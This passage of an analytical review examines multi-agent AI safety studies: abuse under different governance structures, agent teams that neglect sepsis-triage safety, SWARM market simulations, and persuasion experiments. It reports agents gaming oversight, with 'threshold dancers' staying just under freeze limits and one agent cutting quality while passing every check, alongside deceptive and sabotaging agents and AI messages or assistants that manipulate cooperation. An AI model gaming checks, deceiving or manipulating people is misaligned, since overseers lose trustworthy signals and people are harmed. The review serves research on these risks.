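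The results also do not show which part of a structure prevents abuse. GPT-5-mini did worst under concentrated authority, while Claude did worst under the federal system, with its courts and auditors. The systems differed in their roles, economies and number of agents as well as in oversight. With so few runs, Claude's true rate under the federal system could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

The scoring method probably overstates how common abuse was. Human reviewers agreed with 82 percent of the judge's flags in a sample of 200 segments, but each of the 180 runs contained about 156 segments, and a single flag made the whole run a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one innocent segment in 200, more than half of clean runs would fail. The rubric's examples of corruption also include a report that fuel smugglers were bribing transport officers, which could be an event in the story rather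 than something an agent did. The checker in Emergence World made a similar mistake when it flagged truthful reports of crime.

According to the paper, light safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes and collusion, reduced abuse in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe cases. However, the comparisons needed to show this had not yet been run. The paper also does not break down the rates of abuse by role, so it cannot show whether agents with the power to punish were more abusive than the others.

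### Responsibility without penalties

Harm can also occur because every agent leaves a problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. None of the agents was aggressive, and nobody imposed sanctions.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. An agent that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half the cases, and according to the task description, a missed case was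 fatal.

Single agents usually gave more weight to catching cases than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and small with two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. They made one programmer, the "safety lead", responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it edit any file. The "safety document" set out safety requirements for everyone before work began. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance increasing readership against limiting misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models.

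| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

A safety lead closed the gap in the sepsis task but had almost no effect on its own for the recommender. Combining the safety lead with the document was more reliable. In the sepsis task, group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either.

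In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. For the recommender they account for only 16 percent, so teams must also have gone wrong in other ways. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

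Assigning responsibility gives one agent, the lead, the job of finding problems and the authority to correct them, but unlike a sanction, it leaves every agent's payoff unchanged. That is enough when the other agents are willing to cooperate and have only assumed that another agent would handle the problem. A free rider that keeps its tokens does so deliberately and would have no reason to stop. The lead could undo some of the damage by repairing a file that an aggressive agent had sabotaged, but the aggressive agent would lose nothing by trying again.

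Paliskara and colleagues also found that leaders helped teams whose agents served different users. In the token budget setting, they added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. Claude teams did better with this lead at every team size, whether the lead had sole power to start and stop jobs or could only give advice. In the merge queue, a lead that knew the order of priorities and cut the least valuable fix brought teams to 97 percent of the best achievable result. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they knew the order themselves, so their main problem had been a lack of information.

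Advice may have been enough because Claude agents seldom interfered with one another's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents interfered far more often, but they never worked under a lead. Testing them with a lead that can only advise and with one that can control jobs would show whether aggressive agents follow advice or whether the lead needs that control.

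## When penalties lower welfare without reducing harm

Giving an agent or a program the power to punish is worthwhile only if the penalties prevent more harm than they cause. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), a simulation framework that Raeli Savitt released in 2026, tests this in markets that mix honest agents with aggressive ones. In its main result, a market with strict enforcement had 40 percent lower welfare than one without enforcement, and was no safer.

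Most of the agents follow fixed scripts and do not run on language models. There are four main types:

- Honest agents try to finish their tasks and seldom have to redo anything.
- Opportunistic agents go for the highest immediate payoff, and the quality of their work varies widely.
- Deceptive agents make their work look good while getting almost nothing done.
- Adversarial agents try to do as much damage as they can.

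### How the simulation counts harm and welfare

When two agents interact, the software looks at four signals: how far the task progressed, how much work the agents had to redo, how often a checker rejected it, and how engaged the agents seemed. It combines them into a score v between −1 and 1, in which task progress counts for 40 percent and each of the others for 20. It then converts the score into p, the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial:

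p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent. The best possible score gives 88 percent and the worst gives 12.

"Toxicity" is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accepted. It was 0.30 in the market without enforcement, so an accepted interaction had, on average, a 30 percent chance of being harmful. There was little room to lower it, because even a market of only honest agents, whose average p was 0.742, would have a toxicity of about 0.26.

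Toxicity is also only an estimate of harm. Deceptive agents inflate some of the signals it depends on, so actual harm could be higher. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked p against human judgements.

To see how payoffs work, take an interaction with p = 0.7. In the market without enforcement, a beneficial interaction is worth 2 to the two agents together. A harmful one costs them 1 and does damage of 2 to everyone else. On average, then:

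surplus for the two agents = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1

harm to others = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

If the agents split the surplus equally, each earns 0.55. A 10 percent tax would leave each with 0.495. If each agent paid for the full harm instead, it would end up with 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. Agents also get a bonus for a good reputation.

Welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to others unless causing that harm lowers the agents' own payoffs.

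### One penalty at a time

The researchers varied five kinds of penalty separately and ran each setting five times. An audit is a random check. A freeze shuts out an agent whose recent toxicity exceeds a limit, so a lower limit is stricter. When reputations fade, an agent loses part of its standing each round and has to earn it back.

| Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Tax raised from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136.2 → 72.4 |
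| Chance of an audit raised from 0 to 50% | 0.299 → 0.300 | 111.9 → 106.7 |
| Freeze limit lowered from 0.65 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147.0 → 108.5 |
| Freeze limit lowered from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 108.5 → 38.2 |
| Fading of reputations raised from 0 to 30% a round | 0.292 → 0.303 | 117.7 → 108.2 |
| Charge for harm raised from 0 to 100% | 0.315 → 0.315 | 262.1 → −67.5 |

Raising the tax to 30 percent nearly halved welfare, and toxicity rose slightly. Part of the lost welfare is the tax itself, which the SWARM project site describes as a percentage deducted from payoffs. At 30 percent, agents left with 72 must have earned about 103 before tax and paid 31. The simulation counts those 31 as lost, but a real market operator would have the money and could spend it or pay it back. In a separate test, a 15 percent tax lowered welfare by 15 percent, from 165 to 140, so the whole loss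 may have been the tax.

Audits made no clear difference to either measure. The researchers suggest that deterrence may already reach its maximum at low audit rates, or that the penalties were too weak. The first explanation is unlikely, since toxicity was the same with no audits. The risk of an audit cannot deter agents that follow a script, whatever the penalty.

The same objection applies to fading reputations. The researchers argue that fading discourages cooperative agents that rely on accumulated trust, but a scripted agent cannot become discouraged. Since reputation adds directly to payoffs, fading lowers welfare even if no agent changes its behavior. The differences are also small enough that they remain somewhat uncertain after five runs.

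Freezes were the exception, since lowering their threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8 percent, closing about two fifths of the gap to an all-honest market. Freezes can work on scripted agents because they remove an agent from the market without needing it to change its behavior. A threshold of 0.20 was too strict, probably because honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26 and would often have exceeded it.

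### Was strict enforcement really no safer?

The main result compares two scenarios. The scenario without enforcement had a welfare of 181.4 and a toxicity of 0.300. The strict scenario, with a 10 percent tax and a freeze limit of 0.35, had a welfare of 108.5 and the same toxicity. However, the scenarios also had different agents and payoffs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of enforcement.

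The payoffs favoured the strict market. A beneficial interaction there was worth 2.5 to the two agents and a harmful one lost them 1.5, so an interaction with p = 0.7 produced a surplus of 1.3, compared with 1.1 in the other market. The lower welfare must therefore have come from the penalties, from fewer interactions or from the different mix of agents.

The tests of single penalties are more informative because they seem to change only one setting of the strict scenario. Removing the tax raised welfare by 28 points, and loosening the freeze limit to 0.65 raised it by 38. If the two effects add up, a strict market with both changes would have had a welfare of about 175, close to the 181 of the market without enforcement. So the penalties probably caused most of the loss.

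But loosening the freeze limit also raised toxicity from 0.300 to 0.327, so strict enforcement did make its own market safer, contrary to the claim that it brought no gain in safety. The two scenarios had the same toxicity only because the strict one would have been more toxic without that enforcement.

Freezes may even have raised total value once harm is subtracted. In the strict scenario, a harmful interaction did damage of 3 to others. After subtracting that damage, an average interaction was worth 0.21 with the loose freeze limit and 0.40 with the strict one. The published payoffs suggest that freezes reduced the number of interactions by about a third, so total value after harm would have risen by about a quarter. This rough estimate ignores reputation bonuses and audit penalties. By the same method, the 30 percent tax lowered total value even when its revenue is counted.

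Total harm can also fall while toxicity stays the same, because toxicity is an average over accepted interactions. If enforcement halves the number of accepted interactions at the same toxicity, others suffer half as much harm. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the lost interactions were worth.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

The charge for harm produced the most dramatic result in the table. Economists have long recommended such charges because a factory that has to pay for its pollution will pollute only when the product is worth more than the damage. Here, raising the charge from 0 to 100 percent lowered welfare from 262 to −67.5 without changing toxicity. The researchers conclude that a 100 percent charge makes this market unsustainable.

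Welfare fell by almost exactly 33 points for every 10 percentage points added to the charge. This linear decline means that the same interactions took place at every level and only the deduction changed, which is why toxicity stayed the same.

The charge also seems to count the harm twice, because the payoff formula charges each of the two agents separately. At 100 percent, they pay 1.2 between them for harm of 0.6. The published totals fit this reading. A setting of 50 percent would then cover the full harm, and at that setting welfare was 97 and the market was still worthwhile. The project site also calls charges of 50 percent and above "full externality pricing".

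Much of the collapse comes from how welfare is calculated. The calculation leaves out the harm to others at 0 percent, subtracts it once at 50 percent, and subtracts it twice at 100 percent. Since the agents behaved the same throughout, traders and outsiders together were equally well off at every setting, provided that the charges went to those harmed.

The same problem explains another claim on the project site, the "purity paradox", that populations with only 20 percent honest agents had 55 percent higher welfare than fully honest ones. According to the site, this is a measurement artifact that disappears when the charge reaches 50 percent, at which point honest populations did 43 percent better. Aggressive agents had seemed to raise welfare because the simulation did not count the harm they did to everyone else.

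### What happened when agents could respond

A charge for harm is meant to make agents turn down interactions that harm others more than they benefit the agents. Under the payoffs in the market without enforcement, two agents gain from any interaction with p above 0.33, but the harm to others outweighs their gain unless p is above 0.6. For example, an interaction with p = 0.5 gives the two agents a combined 0.5 and does 1 in harm to others. If each agent were charged for half the harm, the pair would lose 0.5 and have a reason to refuse, but the scripted agents went ahead anyway.

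A companion experiment used an adaptive standard for accepting interactions and added agents that learned to improve their work after a rejection. With the charge at 100 percent, toxicity was 34 percent lower than with a fixed standard, and welfare recovered by 137 percent. This agrees with the pricing experiments described earlier, in which agents adjusted to penalties they had not been told about. It also supports the view that toxicity stayed constant more because of the fixed scripts than because of the charge.

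However, the charge may have contributed little to the improvement. The adaptive version did better at every level of the charge, so some of the gain must have come from choosing partners more carefully. Agents that refuse to deal with bad partners also penalize them, since a rejected agent earns nothing from the deal. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to report how much toxicity fell as the charge rose among adaptive agents alone.

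Several further tests used language models, all of them old by the standards of late 2026. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents, with nearly the same average payoff. This suggests the scoring works on text from a language model, but does not show how such agents would react to a tax or a freeze.

In a market with deceptive agents, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible deals. The researchers compare this to a used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones stop buying. Refusing so often protects an agent from fraud, but honest sellers also lose trade, so welfare can fall sharply even without enforcement. Comparing this refusal rate with the same model's rate among honest partners would show how much of it was caution about deception.

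In another test, agents instructed to be safe scored as slightly more toxic than others because the scoring counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A fine based on these toxicity scores would have punished them for being careful.

### Staying just under the limit

Some of the aggressive agents had scripts designed to get around freezes. After a freeze, an "adaptive adversary" behaves well until its score recovers, then goes back to doing damage. A "threshold dancer" keeps its score just good enough to avoid a freeze.

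The scenario with threshold dancers had the highest welfare of the seven, at 354.8, nearly twice that of the market without enforcement. Its toxicity was high, at 0.353, and every run failed the researchers' combined test for safety and activity. The welfare figure again leaves out harm to others. With that harm included, an average interaction in this scenario was worth 0.24, compared with 0.50 in the market without enforcement.

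It is unclear how closely the dancers kept to the limit. The researchers write that these agents operated just below a freeze limit of about 0.35, but their list of settings gives 0.80 for this scenario. The result would show agents exploiting a strict rule if the limit was 0.35, but the effect of a very loose rule if it was 0.80, because agents could then have behaved much worse without being frozen.

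A second example does not depend on that setting. One simulated agent started with good work, then gradually lowered the quality over 579 interactions until it had cut its costs by 98 percent. It kept passing every pass-or-fail check, including one on the share of its work that others accepted, but measures that tracked small changes in average quality detected the decline.

The researchers therefore recommend penalties that rise gradually with the estimated harm, so that an agent gains no particular advantage by stopping just short of a limit. This makes sense for agents that respond to costs, like the firms that might have exploited the fixed limits in *Institutional AI*. But the charge for harm was already gradual and had no effect on scripted agents, while freezes, which have a sharp limit, did affect them. A market with both kinds of agent would probably need a gradual charge for ordinary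 cases and a freeze for agents that ignore the charge.

### A steady market and one that shut down

Without enforcement, toxicity stayed roughly level over the 20 rounds of the simulation, and the outcome was low but steady. This is weak evidence about whether mixed populations remain stable in general, because the scripts rule out most of the ways a decline could start. Agents could not copy a more profitable strategy, and honest agents could not give up on the others.

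By contrast, in the scenario with a coordinated attack by adversarial agents, interactions fell to zero after an early period of exploitation and stayed there. Total welfare was 110, compared with 181 in the market without enforcement, while toxicity before interactions stopped was only slightly higher, at 0.308.

The safety mechanisms helped cause the shutdown, which the researchers describe as a state in which those mechanisms eventually stop the whole system, with agents locked out of the market. The SWARM package page describes a demonstration of the attack in which the system collapses around round 12. If the main version stopped at about the same time, it had produced just over 9 points of welfare a round before then, the same as the market without enforcement. The loss would then have come almost entirely from the rounds in which nobody could trade.

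A shutdown also ends the harm, so it could still be the right response to an attack. But freezing every agent is a crude way to stop a few. The simulation would be more useful if its results also covered the same attack with freezes switched off.

### Is there a tipping point at 50 percent?

The project site lists an "ecosystem collapse threshold" of 50 percent adversarial agents. The entry is one line in a table, with "phase transition" as the evidence. It leaves out how many agents there were, which penalties applied, how many runs the figure comes from and what counted as a collapse.

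The package page is more specific, putting the transition between 37.5 and 50 percent, based on 11 scenarios. It adds that adjusting the penalties delayed collapse but did not prevent it, and describes collusion detection as the most important defence. The two percentages correspond to three and four agents out of eight, so the transition may reflect a difference of only one agent. The scenarios may also have differed in other ways, as the two behind the headline result did. Locating a threshold would require changing only the share of adversarial agents and running each mixture many times.

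The payoffs do not support a threshold of 50 percent either. Interactions with honest agents have an average p of 0.742, and those with adversarial agents 0.098. (The second figure is below the formula's minimum of 0.12, so at least one of the published settings must be wrong.) Under the payoffs of the market without enforcement, harm to others exceeds the agents' surplus once about 22 percent of accepted interactions are adversarial, and the surplus itself disappears at about 63 percent. If "collapse" means that trading stops, as it did in the attack scenario, the threshold would depend largely on when freezes lock agents out.

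Other experiments give very different figures. In the fishery described earlier, one greedy agent in five was enough to empty the lake every time. Willis and colleagues found that welfare collapsed in all their games as the share of selfish strategies in a group grew, but how fast and how far it fell depended on the model and the game. Gemini's strategies held up best in the public goods game and Claude's in the collective risk game.

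*Indirect tipping* (Flint and Aiello, 2026) cites theoretical estimates that a determined minority must make up between 10 and 40 percent of a population to overturn an established convention. Agents' preferences and the pattern of contacts between them both affect the figure. The wide range is another reason to doubt that a single threshold applies everywhere, although changing a convention differs from destroying a market because the new convention may work just as well.

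A group can also survive a much larger share of agents that are told to be adversarial but do not reliably act that way. In *system level safety evaluations*, the research group Equilibria Network describes preliminary experiments in which ten language-model agents made 30 rounds of joint investment decisions by direct, representative or delegated voting. Between 0 and 90 percent of the agents were told to sabotage the group while seeming reasonable. The group's decision-making broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high, partly because they drifted back towards cooperation. Similarly, in the tests of Claude 3.5 models in SWARM, none of 19 comparisons across 54 episodes with adversarial prompts showed a reliable change in behaviour.

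## Raising cooperation through information and persuasion

The penalties in SWARM's markets took income from honest agents as well as aggressive ones. Changing only what agents know takes nothing from anyone, and conversation alone helped some groups preserve a shared fishery. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this approach in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, where a program decided how much past behaviour each agent saw.

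Twenty agents running on Llama-3-70B played the prisoner's dilemma in a random network, with about five neighbours each. In each of 20 rounds, each agent played all its neighbours and could treat each one differently. The payoffs were the same as in the two-player tournaments by Willis and colleagues. Each agent had instructions to earn as many points as possible.

### A governor that chooses what agents see

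The governor learned by trial and error which choices brought the highest reward, and its reward was the total payoff of all the agents. In each round it picked one of three things to show each agent:

- the result of the agent's last game with that partner
- that result, plus how often the agent and the partner had cooperated in the past
- that result, plus how often the agent and its neighbours as a group had cooperated

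A fourth option, giving no information, applied only in the first round. Chen and colleagues compared the governor with three fixed policies, each of which always showed the same thing. Welfare in the table is the two players' combined points per game, from 2 if both defect to 6 if both cooperate.

| What agents saw | Cooperation, average | Cooperation, last round | Welfare, average | Welfare, last round |
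|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's choice | 88% | 100% | 5.59 | 6.00 |
| Last game and neighbourhood | 76% | 88% | 5.16 | 5.58 |
| Last game only | 62% | 80% | 4.64 | 5.28 |
| Last game and partner's record | 11% | 4% | 2.51 | 2.16 |

Cooperation also rose over time under two of the fixed policies, so the governor itself added about 12 percentage points over the better of the two. Each result is an average of ten runs.

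The agents' reactions to their last game explain most of the rise. In separate tests, an agent always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected if exactly one of the two had defected. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49 percent of the time. Two agents that have both defected therefore both cooperate in the next game about one time in four, and they always cooperate after that. If agents began by tossing a coin, these rates alone would take cooperation from 50 percent to about 97 percent in 20 rounds. The real population reached 80 percent when agents saw only the last game.

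Showing agents each partner's record had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory makes agents less forgiving. Many agents defected more or less at random in the early rounds, and those defections stayed on their records. An average over several neighbours would have hidden any one agent's early defections.

The agents' reactions also depended on how the prompts were worded. Adding one sentence that asked the model to act as if it were taking part raised first-round cooperation from zero to about half. When the prompts gave cooperation rates as numbers, agents reacted sharply to thresholds such as 70 percent, so the researchers replaced the numbers with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often".

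### How a committed defector would fare

All 20 agents ran on the same model with the same goal, and none was committed to exploitation. The published reactions suggest that an agent that sees only its last game would cooperate with a permanent defector in about a third of rounds. The defector would earn about 2.3 points a round, less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. Its partner would earn 0.7.

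Information about the neighbourhood would help the defector. Agents that had often cooperated, and knew that their neighbours had too, always cooperated after mutual defection. They would therefore cooperate with a permanent defector roughly every second round, and it would earn slightly more than 3 points. The best fixed policy in a uniform population could thus be the easiest to exploit in a mixed one. A partner's record would expose the defector, but showing records destroyed cooperation among the ordinary agents.

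Newer models have similar trouble with records. *CoopEval* included games in which partners changed every round and each model saw what its new partner had recently done. Welfare in these games got 32 percent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly. Adding the histories of the partner's earlier partners lowered the figure to 23 percent, although results varied widely between games. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

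Verbal judgements worked better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which agents took turns as donor and recipient and no pair met twice. A donor could accept a loss to give the recipient a larger benefit. The recipient could then post a public message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism. Six of the eight models never gave anything without these messages, but the models cooperated 60 to 100 percent of the time when recipients could post them.

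A selfish donor has a reason to give if a good reputation brings it a gift in the next round. Giving costs c now and brings b one round later, so it pays if

γ × b ≥ c

where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. The argument fails if everyone knows when the game will end, because a good reputation is worthless in the last round. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some conventional models gave anyway.

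Zhu and colleagues also tested groups that included exploiters. When one agent always refused to give and never posted, the others gave it less as they dealt with it more. In a harder test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers because they checked the accusations against their own experience.

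Gossip comes close to a sanction, since an agent with a bad reputation loses gifts. But withholding gifts saves agents money, which removes the second-order free-rider problem described earlier. Gossip also let agents explain themselves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, without telling agents which was good, cooperation dropped sharply.

### Messages that frighten agents into cooperating

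Agents can also cooperate more because someone pressures them to. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated a network of 80 agents in which a few hubs had many connections and most agents had few. The agents followed an equation and did not run on a language model. Their chance of cooperating rose with their disposition to cooperate and with the number of messages they had received, weighted by their susceptibility.

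Every ten steps, Llama-3.3-70B proposed a plan for the next message, including its theme, intensity and target. The researchers added variants, many of them deliberately manipulative, to make six candidates. They compared three ways of choosing:

- With no filter, the software picked the candidate likely to raise cooperation most.
- A simple filter rejected fear, misleading or exaggerated claims and very intense messages, then picked the most intense candidate left.
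- Full governance used the same filter but favoured gentler messages. It also weakened each message by 30 percent and made its effect fade faster.

Without a filter, the software chose a fear message aimed at hubs all ten times. The language model had proposed only factual messages with a moral theme. The fear messages came from the researchers' test candidates, and the software chose them because its selection rule counted only cooperation.

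To judge the results, de Curtò and de Zarzà multiplied four values, each between 0 and 1:

score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

Integrity is meant to fall when messages distort what agents believe, and fairness when hubs are treated very differently from other agents. Because the values are multiplied, a high value for one cannot fully make up for a low value for another. For example, cooperation of 0.90 and autonomy of 0.70 give 0.63, while cooperation of 0.77 and autonomy of 0.98 give 0.75.

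| | No filter | Simple filter | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Combined score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The unfiltered messages rank first on cooperation alone but last on the combined score. The simple filter accounts for most of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the ranges for the simple filter and full governance overlapped.

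The autonomy figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It equals 1 minus 0.18 times the agents' average exposure to messages, weighted by susceptibility. The same exposure raises cooperation in the agents' equation, so the simulation has a built-in trade-off between autonomy and cooperation. Agents could not recognise or refuse manipulative messages. If autonomy is left out, the scores are 0.743 without a filter, 0.764 with the simple filter and 0.752 with full governance. Unfiltered messages still score lowest, but only narrowly, and the simple filter scores highest.

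A run without any messages would have been a useful comparison. Cooperation started at about 65 percent. If it had stayed there, and the other three values had been perfect because no agent was under pressure, the score would have been about 0.65. Frightening the agents may therefore have been no better, by the researchers' measure, than sending them no messages.

The study does not test committed exploiters either. "Adversarial" refers to the candidate messages, and the equation cannot represent an agent that always defects. Even an agent with the least cooperative disposition possible and no exposure to messages would cooperate 44 percent of the time.

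### The same cooperation can have different causes

The objection to measuring only cooperation applies to other scores too. The firms that divided a market between them were also cooperating, at their customers' expense. Even where cooperation is welcome, agents may give because they think they should, because others do, or because they benefit, and some of these motives may last better than others when conditions change.

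In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to tell such motives apart. Twelve agents, prompted to have tendencies ranging from selfish to strongly group-minded, played a public goods game in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, and included the answers in its later prompts.

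Asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens in all four models tested, without any reward or penalty. The reasons seem to differ between models. When a Mistral agent had given less than it considered acceptable, it made up about two thirds of the gap in the next round, other things being equal. GPT-4o-mini agents, which reported no norm a quarter of the time, made up almost none of the gap, so their stated norms apparently had little to do with what they gave.

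Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' answers may not describe what drives their choices. But a designer who saw only the contributions would have no reason to suspect any difference.

They also replaced four of the twelve agents partway through with agents whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. When the replacement came after 20 rounds, the newcomers were giving almost as much as everyone else within five rounds, but some of the gap remained when it came after only ten. This is encouraging for groups that meet agents with low standards, but the newcomers were free to adjust, and an agent with a fixed goal of exploiting the group might not adjust.

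### Do the gains last?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor de Curtò and de Zarzà tested the effect of switching off their intervention. In Chen and colleagues' study, cooperation would probably have survived, because the governor had brought every pair to mutual cooperation by about round 10, and agents that saw only their last game always continued it. A newcomer that defected would have disrupted only its own pairs.

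It is less clear whether the gain in cooperation would last in the second study. Exposure fades by 6 percent per step before any governance, so about half the direct effect of a message would be gone after 11 steps. But cooperation under full governance was 77 percent, while the published equation gives about 67 percent for agents with their original dispositions. Their dispositions must have become more cooperative during the run, and that part of the gain might last. The study had no run without messages, so it is impossible to tell whether the messages caused that change.

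Persuasion may have to be repeated constantly, and a failed attempt can make the next one less likely to work. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance*, modelled groups in which some cooperators give up some of their payoff to persuade defectors to contribute. If the first attempt has a 30 percent chance of working and each failure halves the chance for the next, a defector is persuaded within three attempts 45 percent of the time. This rises to 87 percent if each failure instead increases the chance by half. A persuaded defector contributes in that round but keeps its strategy, so cooperators have to persuade it again in the next round.

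The best evidence on how long persuasion works comes from a study of people. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 participants played a five-round game in small groups. Each player had 10 tokens per round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player to be sure of preventing a flood. If it fell short, everyone had an 80 percent chance of losing the tokens they had kept. Before finalising their contributions, some players talked to an AI assistant that encouraged them either to give more or to give less.

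| Assistant | Rounds in which the group reached its target (of 5) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Encouraged giving | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| Encouraged giving, tailored to the player | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| Encouraged keeping | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| Encouraged keeping, tailored to the player | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The benefit of encouraging people to give faded after the first round, even though the assistant talked to them every round. The harm from encouraging selfishness lasted throughout the game.

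However, the cooperative assistant typically suggested giving only one more token, while the selfish one suggested keeping two or three more. Contributions above the target were also wasted, so players in a group that had passed it comfortably had good reason to give less next time. A fairer test of whether selfishness is easier to spread would use a cooperative assistant that suggested equally large changes, in groups that usually fell short of the target.
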